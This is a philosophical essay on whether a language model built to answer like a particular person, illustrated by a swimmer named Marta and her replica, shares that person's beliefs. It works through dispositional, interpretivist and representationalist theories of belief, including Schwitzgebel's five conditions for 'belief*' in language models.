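# Dispositional theories of belief and whether a language model that matches a person's speech shares that person's beliefs

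## What would it mean for a language model to share a person's beliefs?

Dispositional theories of belief, a family of views in the philosophy of mind, hold that believing something consists in tending to act, speak and react in certain ways. Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, tends to take an umbrella, to say "yes" if asked whether it is raining, and to feel surprise on stepping out into sunshine. Versions of the idea go back at least to the early 1930s. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide a new test case, because engineers can now build one that answers questions much as a particular living person would. If belief consists in such tendencies, and the model has the person's tendencies, then the model seems to believe what the person believes.

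Suppose Marta has swum in the same river for thirty years and has written hundreds of newspaper columns about it. A programmer builds a language model to answer as Marta would. A visitor asks each whether the pool below the weir is safe for swimming. Marta says it is, except for a day or two after heavy rain, and the model gives the same answer in nearly the same words. Marta is the original, and the model is her replica. Marta believes the pool is safe, and the question is whether the replica believes it too.

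In philosophy, belief is the attitude we have when we regard something as true, such as that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). It doesn't require reflection or even being awake. Marta believes that the pool is safe even while she is asleep. She believes a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. Marta believes that the pool is safe, the visitor hopes so, and the council's lawyer doubts it.

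Two parties share a belief when both believe the same proposition. Millions of people share the belief about Trenton and have little else in common. So whether the replica shares Marta's belief is a much smaller question than whether it is Marta, or whether she could live on in it after her death. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) takes up that larger question. It starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is a web of psychological connections, which can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A shared belief would be just one of these connections.

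The word "I" complicates the comparison. When Marta says "I learned to swim here", the proposition is about Marta. If the replica produces the same sentence, either "I" refers to the replica and the sentence is false, or "I" refers to Marta and the replica is not talking about itself. So the replica can produce Marta's sentence without expressing the same proposition. The simplest approach is to set such sentences aside and let *p* stand for a proposition like the one about the pool, which stays the same whoever expresses it.

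### How a replica is made

As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, training a language model adjusts its numerical weights so that it estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). To generate text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. Training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any passage and is not tied to any one person's voice.

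There are two main ways to make such a model imitate Marta. One is fine-tuning, or training the model further on her own writings so that its weights shift towards her opinions and phrasing. Researchers made DigiDan, a replica of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, this way. The other is prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. The programmer puts an interview with Marta, or her answers to a survey, into the text the model receives before the visitor's question, and instructs it to answer as she would. Developers set up invented characters the same way. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes a simulated town whose inhabitants each start from a written backstory giving their job, relationships and goals. A prompted replica's tendencies belong to the model and the prompt together, since the same model with a different prompt will answer as somebody else.

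### Dispositions

A tendency of this kind is called a "disposition", which is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in the cupboard. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes dispositions with conditionals: if certain conditions hold, a thing will respond, or will probably respond, in a certain way. The event that brings about the conditions is the trigger, and the response is the manifestation. In Marta's case, the trigger is a visitor asking about the pool, and the manifestation is Marta saying that it is safe.

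The conditional is only a rule of thumb, however. On the simplest analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M were C to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, though it would not break if struck. A dead electrical wire may be attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would then conduct if touched, though while dead it lacks the disposition to conduct. Not everyone accepts these verdicts, but they extend naturally to speech. Marta with laryngitis would not say that the pool is safe, but she is still disposed to say it. If Marta were secretly typing a chatbot's answers, the chatbot would say what she says without having her dispositions.

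A single belief comes with many dispositions. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so in the right circumstances, to go to the fridge when they want a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to feel surprised on finding none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel sorts such dispositions into behavioural, "phenomenal" (dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the surprise) and "cognitive" (dispositions to enter further mental states, such as the conclusion). Together they make up the belief's dispositional profile. Verbal dispositions, which are dispositions to produce or assent to certain words in certain circumstances, are one part of it.

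No single item in the profile is necessary or sufficient for belief. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may deny having any. His denial doesn't count against his believing that he has some, because his stinginess explains it and he still fits the rest of the profile. Whether someone has a belief depends on how much of its profile they fit and how central those parts are. Someone who fits much of the profile but also lacks much of it is a case of in-between belief, where neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right.

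### Three families of theory

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe *p* is to have enough of *p*'s dispositional profile. Narrow versions exclude dispositions to have conscious experiences from the profile, and wide versions include them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's narrow version, in which people believe *p* when they are inclined to act in ways that would generally get them what they want if *p* and their other beliefs were true.

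Interpretivism is the view that a system believes *p* if, on the best interpretation of its behaviour, it believes *p*. Dennett, whom DigiDan copied, held that a system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretivist, imagined someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out simultaneously what the speaker means and what the speaker believes.

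Representationalists hold that to believe *p* is to have an inner representation with the content *p* that plays the right causal role, for instance by being available for reasoning and planning. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an innate "language of thought". A representationalist can agree that believers usually have the dispositions the dispositionalist lists, but will treat these dispositions as effects of the belief and evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view.

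### The inference

The reasoning that leads from Marta's dispositions to the replica's belief has three premises:

1. To believe *p* is to have enough of *p*'s dispositional profile.
2. The replica matches the original's verbal dispositions.
3. Verbal dispositions are enough of the profile.
4. So the replica believes *p* if the original does.

The first premise is dispositionalism. "Enough" is short for a phrase in Schwitzgebel (2013), *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, which requires the match with the profile to hold "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". An interpretivist can make a parallel argument by putting "to be best interpreted as believing *p*" into the first premise and changing the third so that what the replica says gives an interpreter enough evidence for that interpretation.

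The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the original's belief shows in the original's speech. It usually does, but a stock counterexample in the literature is a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. A replica built from this man's letters would repeat the official line. A defender of the inference can reply that the Muscovite is also disposed to speak freely if the political climate changes, and that a replica with *all* of his verbal dispositions would do the same. That seems right, but it means that premise (2) has to cover circumstances well beyond anything the man wrote down.

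Representationalists reject premise (1). They hold that even if the replica talks exactly as Marta does, whether it shares her beliefs depends on what goes on inside it. They need not deny the conclusion, since the replica might contain a suitable representation.

Premise (2) is an empirical claim, so people can dispute it whatever theory of belief they hold. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (2026) distinguishes behaviourist, representational and phenomenal senses in which a personalised model might be someone's "digital twin", and argues that current systems fail in all three. A model may also lack stable dispositions to compare with the person's. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel describes asking ChatGPT 4.5 in early 2025 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes favoured one, sometimes the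 other, and sometimes declined to choose. He tested only one general-purpose chatbot, which is now well out of date, and a replica with a long interview in its prompt may be steadier. But if a replica's answer about the pool changed with each rewording of the question, it would have no stable disposition to match Marta's settled opinion.

The critics of premise (3) are mostly dispositionalists, or close to it. They accept that belief is a matter of dispositions but think that talk is too small a part of a person's dispositional profile. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief requires dispositions to bodily action in a shared world, a purely text-based model could never believe anything, whereas if linguistic dispositions suffice, it potentially could. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) argues that sincere endorsement is not enough for belief even in humans. Someone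 who affirms that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, but does not treat them that way, does not fully believe it. Others require feeling, either as well as action or instead of it. Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced, and wide dispositionalists generally count conscious experience as part of the profile.

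### Four grades of match

Whether premises (2) and (3) are plausible depends on what "matches" means. A replica matches the original if their dispositions agree over some range of circumstances, which can be narrow or vast.

The weakest grade is a survey match, in which the replica gives the same answers as the original to a fixed list of questions. Researchers can measure it precisely as the share of questions on which the two agree. But a model might get many of Marta's answers right by guessing from her age and home town, and a matching answer doesn't establish what the replica would say to a further question.

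An acquaintance match is harder. It requires that people who know Marta cannot tell the replica's speech from hers, even when they can choose their own questions and know her jokes and the topics she keeps returning to. The significance of the result depends on who the judges are and how long they can question the replica.

In a complete verbal match, the replica would give answers with the same content as Marta's, with the same likelihood, in every possible conversation. The wording could differ, since Marta herself would not phrase an answer the same way twice. The possible conversations include ones that nobody will ever hold, such as ones in which the visitor lies to Marta, argues with her, or reports that sewage has leaked into the river. No finite test could establish a complete match, though testing could raise or lower the probability of one.

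The last grade is a complete behavioural match, which covers conduct of every kind. Such a replica would swim in the pool and keep its grandchildren out of the water after a storm. It would need a body, so no text-only model can reach this grade. The thought experiments that make dispositionalism attractive tend to involve this kind of match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown inner constitution who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every way like a normal human being. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points. If so, that is a reason to accept premise (1), but it does not support premise (3), because Rudolfo does much more than talk.

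To share Marta's belief about the pool, the replica has to match her only on the dispositions that belong to that belief, even if it gets her politics badly wrong. But the belief is hard to isolate completely. What Marta would say about the pool tomorrow depends on what she thinks about rain, sewage and the honesty of the water company, so a replica that got those views wrong would eventually get her view of the pool wrong too.

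Even for one belief, a stricter standard of match makes premise (3) more plausible but premise (2) harder to establish. If "matches" means a survey match, (2) may well be true of existing replicas, but (3) is hard to believe, because a questionnaire covers only a small part of the profile. If it means a complete verbal match, (3) becomes a serious philosophical claim, but nobody has shown that (2) is true of any replica. Someone who supports (2) with questionnaire results and defends (3) by imagining endless flawless conversation is using "matches" in two senses, so the conclusion does not follow.

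## If believing is a matter of dispositions, does a matched replica believe?

Premise (1) grew out of a reaction against the idea that belief is a feeling. David Hume thought that believing something depends on how vivid one's idea of it is, and similar views survived into the late nineteenth century. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces the alternative to the psychologist Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". The American pragmatist Charles Peirce added that the actions need not happen, because he thought a belief is a habit, and a habit covers what someone would do in circumstances that may never arise. In 1932 Richard Braithwaite turned this into a definition: to believe *p* is "to be disposed to act as if *p* were true".

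A believer of this kind need not be able to talk. Frank Ramsey gave the example of a chicken that refuses to eat a certain sort of caterpillar because of past unpleasant experiences with it. In Ramsey's view, the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, in the sense that its behaviour is useful if and only if they are poisonous. A text-only replica, by contrast, talks fluently but does nothing else.

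Braithwaite's definition seems too broad, because actors and liars act as if things were true without believing them. A dispositionalist can answer that a liar stops acting this way when nobody is watching, so the liar's dispositions differ from a believer's even when the performance is perfect. Engel thinks the problem is more fundamental, because a believer is also committed to the truth of what they believe.

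The definition also wrongly suggests that each belief has one characteristic output. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gave dispositionalism its classic form by dropping that suggestion. He held that the dispositions involved in knowing and believing have exercises that are "indefinitely heterogeneous", a phrase *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) highlights. His example is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tells others so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Philosophers call this a many-track disposition. Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, compares it to a bank balance. A bank statement sums up a large system of conditionals about what the bank will do, such as how much it will pay out on request and what it will charge. It does not describe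 containers of money inside the building. How the bank keeps track of this is a separate question, for technicians.

Ryle also discussed a case close to the replica's. A parrot might make the same remark as a witty person, in the same situation, and nobody would credit the parrot with a sense of humour. Ryle held that the person's remark differs because it exercises a skill, not because a hidden inner act accompanies it. A skill, for him, is a complex of dispositions, which no camera could record separately from the performance. So on Ryle's view, someone who dismisses Marta's replica as a parrot has to say which dispositions it lacks. That is easy with a real parrot, which may squawk that the pool is safe but has no answer when the visitor asks about the current.

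### Belief and desire together

Even a many-track disposition depends on more than one belief. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go to the station only if he wants to meet her and has roughly correct beliefs about how to get there. Chisholm concluded that nobody can translate statements about a belief into statements about behaviour alone, because the translation will always have to mention other beliefs and desires.

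One response is to define belief and desire together. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that people believe something when, given their desires, needs and external circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Stalnaker paired his definition of belief with one of desire, on which people desire an outcome when they are inclined to do whatever would generally produce it if their beliefs were true. Neither definition works without the other. If Marta wades into the pool, she may think it safe and want a swim, or think it deadly and want to die. Her action fits both pairs of belief and desire, but if she also brings a towel, arranges to meet a friend for lunch and calls her grandchildren in after her, only the first pair explains everything she does. The test for belief therefore applies to a person's whole set of dispositions together.

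Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini show how an artificial system might pass it. They discuss a simulated town in which one character starts with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invites every resident, asks what they would like to do at the party, and uses their answers in its plans. Its desire for a party and its beliefs about its neighbours together make sense of a long series of actions that would otherwise look unconnected.

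### Schwitzgebel's profile and its excuses

Schwitzgebel (2002) responds to Chisholm differently, by giving up the attempt to reduce belief to something else. He only wants to say when it is right to describe a person as believing something, so he can mention other beliefs, desires and feelings. This is why the beer-in-the-fridge profile includes phenomenal and cognitive dispositions as well as behavioural ones.

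All of these dispositions hold only "other things being equal". Joe is disposed to say there is beer in his fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, has not decided to lie and is able to speak. When one of these unstated conditions fails, Schwitzgebel treats Joe's silence as excused, meaning that it does not count against his having the belief. For instance, if the sound of Joe's voice would set off a bomb, he will stay silent but still believe just as firmly that there is beer in his fridge.

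Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule will separate an excused failure from a real gap in the profile, but he offers a useful guide. An excused failure stays within a narrow range of circumstances. Without the bomb, Joe would behave like a believer again. If Joe sincerely denies having beer for no such reason, we expect him to go wrong in other situations too, by buying more on the way home or looking blank when a guest goes to the fridge. The same guide works for a replica. If the server crashes before the replica can answer the question about the pool, the failure is excused. If the replica answers "yes" to one wording of the question and "no" to another, it will probably go wrong in other situations too.

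Some failures fall between the two. Schwitzgebel describes a child who reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but is unsure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. It is fair to say that she believes it if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but saying so would be misleading in a conversation about European settlement. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the best description of it changes. Someone who asks whether the replica shares Marta's belief may likewise need to say what they want the answer for.

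### Are there any such profiles?

Moore and Botterill (2023) make the most direct attack on this account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. They argue that most beliefs have no typical dispositions at all, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else in that person's mind. Socrates, for example, drank from a cup that he believed contained hemlock, though most people with that belief would put the cup down.

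Moore and Botterill divide beliefs into three classes. A few beliefs, such as that it is raining or that there is beer in the fridge, have customary links to action. These links depend on common desires, since a person who thought alcohol contaminated a house might throw the beer out or leave. Other beliefs affect action in many different ways. Of two people who believe it is half past six in the morning, one might go back to sleep while the other gets up to catch a train. Beliefs in the third class, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena, have hardly any link to everyday desires. The only candidate for a typical disposition here is to state the belief if asked, and even that requires a wish to be informative. Moore and Botterill call this the "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism and find it far too thin.

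They themselves hold that beliefs are stored information, which people use in whatever way their other attitudes suggest. They compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various forms of transport. They also object to Schwitzgebel's term for a profile, "stereotype", which he adapts from Hilary Putnam's discussion of tigers. Tigers stereotypically have stripes and four legs. Stripes help us recognise a tiger, but it is a tiger because of an underlying nature that normally produces them. If beliefs were like tigers, something would underlie the dispositions too.

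Schwitzgebel's papers already contain most of a reply. In one of his examples, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous normally refuses to wear them, but might put them on to repel an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel counts that unusual disposition as part of the belief's profile, because it is what a person with the belief would do in that situation. We can treat Socrates the same way. Drinking from the cup when one has accepted a death sentence belongs to the profile of believing that it contains hemlock. The full profile is then far too long to write down. Schwitzgebel accepts this and points out that people who understand the belief can work out new entries as needed, much as they can for being hot-tempered.

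A dispositionalist who wants a definition of belief free of mental terms can use a technique from David Lewis known as Ramsification. They collect the ordinary truths that link beliefs, desires, perception and action into one long sentence, then replace every mental term with a variable. The resulting sentence says that there are states related to each other and to behaviour in these ways, and a belief is whatever state has the relations the sentence assigns to it. Because all the mental terms are replaced together, defining belief partly by desire is no longer circular. Owens (2014) suggests avoiding the circularity differently, by not assigning a separate dispositional profile to each belief. On this view, when we ascribe beliefs and desires to a person, we are describing their entire set of dispositions. That would make it harder for a replica to share one of Marta's beliefs while differing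 from her in its other dispositions.

The reply seems to me a good answer to the claim that profiles do not exist, but a less complete one to the claim about explanation.

Refusing the cup, drinking from it and warning a friend about it all belong to one profile because each makes sense for someone who has the information that the cup contains hemlock. Moore and Botterill take that information to be the belief. Schwitzgebel can say that the proposition unifies the profile even if no item in the head stores it. Other critics, including Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, argue from cognitive science that such items exist.

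Moore and Botterill also think that in-between belief is several different things. Someone who can pick an old friend's name from a list, but can no longer recall it unaided, has a stored belief that is hard to retrieve. A man who feels sure of a higher power in church and doubts it in the seminar room has two conflicting beliefs. They complain that Schwitzgebel fails to distinguish such cases. That is a little unfair, since in his 2002 paper he describes partial forgetting, self-deception and other patterns separately, though without explaining what produces them.

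Their third class of beliefs has an odd consequence for replicas. If believing that Napoleon died on St Helena is little more than being ready to say so and to reason from it, a replica that talks like Marta already has most of the profile for that belief. It has much less of the profile for her belief about the pool, which includes swimming in it. A dispositionalist could accept this and say the replica shares her beliefs about history more fully than her beliefs about the river.

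### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel's 2025 paper defends a more general claim, superficialism about belief, which holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on surface facts and not on the machinery underneath. Philosophers can define the surface differently. For behaviourists, it consists of actual and potential outward behaviour. On that version, a lump of solid balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it always acted and reacted outwardly like a person who does, though no such lump is physically possible. Schwitzgebel's own surface also includes conscious experience and cognitive dispositions, but excludes brain states and low-level architecture.

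He supports this with an alien whose internal workings are as different from ours as they could be. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees online, feels revulsion, recoils, and exclaims something in its own language. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, but would refuse to say this of a being with our architecture and none of these tendencies. The alien is good evidence that a replica's unfamiliar internal workings need not disqualify it, although the alien, like Rudolfo, does much more than talk.

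A second argument concerns what the word "believe" is for. Suppose we reserved it for beings built like us, and said that beings with the same dispositions but a different architecture "schmelieve" things. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. We would soon want a third word for what they have in common, since that is what matters when we choose a birthday present for either of them. We would also need it for new acquaintances, whose architecture we don't know. Schwitzgebel thinks this third word would become the one we ordinarily use, and that its meaning is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

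Representationalists can resist the last step by comparing belief to water. On Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A word covering both liquids would be useful, but many philosophers think only one of them is water. Schwitzgebel replies that belief is more like a personality trait than a chemical. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Psychologists might discover a brain mechanism behind extraversion in humans, but a being with the same dispositions and a different mechanism would be just as extraverted. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel says he would abandon his view if cognitive science ever identified the one structure that people have when they believe a given thing. Until then, he regards representationalism as premature.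 In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he accuses it of treating a cartoon sketch of the mind as real.

Superficialism also makes a replica's origins less important. Marta formed her view by swimming in the river, while the replica got its answers from her columns. For Schwitzgebel, how a believer acquired the dispositions is irrelevant unless having them requires a certain history. Some may require one, and he points out that only an inhabitant of Earth can be disposed to recognise water as the stuff he drank there as a child. Similarly, Marta is disposed to recognise the pool as the place where she has swum for thirty years, but the replica cannot be. On his account, whether this difference stops them sharing the belief that the pool is safe depends on how much it matters to whoever is asking.

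### Belief* and its five conditions

Nobody knows how to settle whether a machine is conscious, so Schwitzgebel proposes a concept, belief*, that avoids the question. A system has the belief* that *p* if it has the right behavioural dispositions and the right cognitive dispositions, counting only cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behaviour. He gives five rough conditions for a language model to have a belief*. In Marta's case, *p* is that the pool is safe except for a day or two after heavy rain.

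1. *Asked directly about* p*, the model consistently outputs* p *or something close to it.* The visitor asks the replica whether the pool is safe, and asks again the next day in other words. The replica should give the same answer with the same warning about rain.
2. *It frequently outputs* p *when* p *is relevant to something else.* The visitor asks where a nephew could practise swimming and does not mention the pool. A replica that believes* *p* should often suggest it.
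3. *It rarely denies* p*, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it.* The replica should not tell another visitor that the whole river is always dangerous. It should also avoid saying that, as a language model, it knows nothing about local rivers. A prompted replica that slips out of character in this way would fail here even if it never contradicted Marta.
4. *When* p *and its other beliefs\* imply some* q *that matters to what comes next, it commonly outputs* q *or enters a state that makes* q *a likelier output later.* The visitor mentions that it poured all night. The replica should advise against swimming today, and if it goes on to plan the visitor's week, it should put the swim several days later.
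5. *These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against* p *comes in.* "Are you sure?" is not evidence, and the replica should hold its ground. A report of a sewage leak is, and it may then change its answer.

The conditions test whether the replica has the belief*, not whether it matches Marta, and a replica can match a person closely and still fail some of them. Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper describes Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana but grows suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes. In some moods she would admit it to her therapist, and in others she would take the admission back. A perfect replica of Geraldine would fail the first and third conditions because it copied her so well. It would be an in-between case of belief*, as she is of belief. A less accurate replica that always gave the same confident answer would do better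 on the conditions.

When Schwitzgebel applied the conditions in March 2025, he judged that language models did not meet them in general, because they too often made things up, reversed themselves and lost track of earlier commitments. For example, on 11 March he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, listed the elements in order, then said cobalt. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, where he found the models' answers very stable and well connected to their other answers. These judgments apply to the chatbots of early 2025, and later models need new tests. But the exception is of limited use for replicas, because a replica of Marta is interesting for her views on matters that are not common knowledge.

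Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. He does not require perfect consistency, since people are inconsistent too. He imagines a robot nursing assistant that returns to the drawer where it left the pills because it has not detected that someone moved them. It will be natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are still there, since that explains where it goes. He expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, and the ordinary meaning of "believe" to change as they do.

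### Verdicts on an ideal replica

Suppose Marta's replica has a body and behaves exactly as she would in every situation. It swims in the pool, keeps children out after a storm and argues with the council. A behaviourist has to say that it believes the pool is safe, because on their view belief consists only in dispositions to behave. If the replica can only produce text, behaviourists can disagree about whether it has the belief, depending on whether they think bodily action is an essential part of the dispositional profile.

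Narrow dispositionalists add cognitive dispositions to the behavioural ones. This changes little for the embodied replica, at least on Stalnaker's version, which identifies the further mental states by their role in explaining behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable form of narrow dispositionalism implies that language agents have beliefs. They use "language agents" to mean systems, like the party planner, that combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. An ideal replica of Marta would do far more than the party planner, so it would have beliefs too.

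The text-only replica is a harder case for narrow dispositionalists, because its only actions are utterances. On Stalnaker's definition, telling the visitor that the pool is safe counts towards believing it if the replica wants to inform the visitor. If it wants to sound like Marta, the same words serve that desire whether or not the pool is safe, so they would indicate a belief about Marta. Narrow dispositionalists therefore need to find conversations in which the two desires would lead to different answers.

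Wide dispositionalism gives a different result even for the embodied replica. If the replica has no conscious experiences, it feels no surprise at finding the pool closed, says nothing silently to itself and has no sense of confidence that the water is clean. Some of its cognitive dispositions are also incomplete, since drawing a conclusion often involves a conscious thought. The replica can't be excused for these gaps as a paralysed person is excused for not swimming, because paralysis blocks one kind of manifestation but leaves feelings and thoughts in place, whereas the non-conscious replica has no feelings to block. It fits one important part of the profile but lacks another, which is why Schwitzgebel says that an entity without experiences could at best be an in-between believer. It could still be a clear case of belief*. On Smithies's view, belief is a disposition to feel conviction,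 so the replica would not be even an in-between believer.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the profile should include experiences. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could know that its members had beliefs and still wonder whether they were conscious. They also say that Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper gives no reason to prefer his view to a narrow one that includes cognitive dispositions.

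His 2025 paper gives two reasons for the in-between verdict. The first is that we ask what our friends believe partly because we care what they think and feel in private. The second is that if someone always spoke of plaid dungarees as hideous but felt secret delight at the sight of them, we would hesitate to say that this person finds them hideous. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because secret delight is evidence against the belief, and a non-conscious replica has no contrary feelings. Schwitzgebel also grants that intuitions probably diverge about beings that behave like us and experience nothing, and he has no strong objection to leaving experience out of the account on pragmatic grounds. So the case for the in-between verdict depends mostly on how much we care about the inner lives of those whose beliefs we describe.

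The verdict also depends on the assumption that the replica is not conscious. Schwitzgebel reported in 2025 that most scientists and most of the public thought no artificial system was conscious yet, and he predicted that this agreement would break down with no accepted test to replace it. Even a conscious replica would need the right kind of experiences. Schwitzgebel's example of an irrelevant experience is the sound of a trumpet. If a mention of the pool produced only that experience in the replica, it would still lack the experiential part of Marta's profile.

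## If believing is being interpretable as a believer, does a matched replica believe?

For an interpretivist, the replica believes that the pool is safe if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. The interpretivist does not have to decide whether the replica feels surprise on learning that the pool is closed. It is harder to say what makes one interpretation better than another and which facts an interpreter can use. Davidson, David Lewis and Dennett disagreed about both.

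### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson called his version radical interpretation. Suppose the visitor meets Marta on the riverbank, and she speaks a language the visitor has never heard. The visitor has to work out what her words mean and what she believes at the same time. Davidson started with the attitude of accepting a sentence as true, which an interpreter can often detect without knowing what any sentence means. *A New Approach to Charity* quotes his proposal to treat this attitude as the crucial notion. If Marta accepts a certain sentence whenever it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, the visitor can guess that the sentence means "it is raining".

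The guess assumes that Marta is usually right about the weather. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into two parts. An interpreter should find the speaker's beliefs mostly consistent with one another (coherence) and, in the interpreter's judgment, mostly true of the surroundings they share (correspondence). Davidson's reason was that if a translation makes Marta wrong about nearly everything, the most likely explanation is a bad translation.

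Interpretation is also holistic, because the visitor cannot work out Marta's beliefs one at a time. A belief is about a weir only if the person who holds it also has many other beliefs, most of them true, about water, walls and rivers. The visitor can start interpreting Marta only because they both stand in the same rain and respond to it.

For Davidson, then, the evidence about a replica would be the sentences it accepts and the circumstances in which it accepts them. Anyone can collect plenty of accepted sentences by questioning the replica. There is much less evidence about the circumstances, because a text-only replica responds to typed messages about rain but not to rain itself.

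In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter far more to work with. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a stranger called Karl, including his inner workings, his history and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He didn't intend anyone to attempt the interpretation, which nobody could carry out. He answered with six constraints, which he took to be part of common sense.

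Two of these principles do the most to settle which beliefs and desires we should ascribe to Karl. Lewis's improved version of Charity requires that some common way of learning from evidence would lead from our life histories to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's life history to roughly his. Karl therefore need not agree with us. If his evidence was misleading, we should ascribe to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, whatever he does has the highest expected utility of his options, calculated from those beliefs and desires.

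The other four concern language. Karl should take part in a convention of truthfulness, in which speakers try to say only what is true and expect the same of each other. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason to be deceptive or secretive. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules, a requirement Lewis called Generativity. Finally, his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

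To apply Lewis's Charity to the replica, we look at its training text. Thirty years of columns by a regular swimmer are decent evidence that the pool is safe, so a reasonable learner with the replica's history might believe it. Rationalization is harder to apply. Lewis complained that a method modelled on Davidson's put too much weight on speech and too little on "belief as manifest in non-linguistic behavior". He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, treating speech as just more behaviour to explain, and the meanings of Karl's words afterwards. A text-only replica produces only words, so it provides little evidence for the first step.

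Dennett's interpreter has a more practical aim: to predict what a system will do next. The interpreter can take the physical stance and calculate from the laws of physics, or take the design stance and rely on what the system is built to do, as we do with an alarm clock. The interpreter can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett held that when the intentional stance works well enough, the beliefs it attributes are "real patterns". A pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description of the data than the "bit map", which lists every detail. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, a shape called a glider travels across the grid. Someone who tracks the glider can predict what will happen without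 calculating every cell.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, turn this into three tests. A good explanation of behaviour is accurate, powerful (it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently), and tractable (its predictions are easy to derive). The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, because nobody can say independently when the apple wants to fall. Someone may think for an hour that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, has beliefs, but the hypothesis that it looks up canned replies predicts its mistakes better.

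Modern language models do better on these tests. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Explaining this output by the model's numerical weights would be correct but impractical. Most of the same output is easy to predict on the hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Lederman and Mahowald accept that such predictions sometimes fail, just as beliefs do not explain a person's shivering or slips of the tongue. But a model that gave radically inconsistent answers about Lu would have no beliefs about Lu, and one that did so on every topic would have no beliefs at all.

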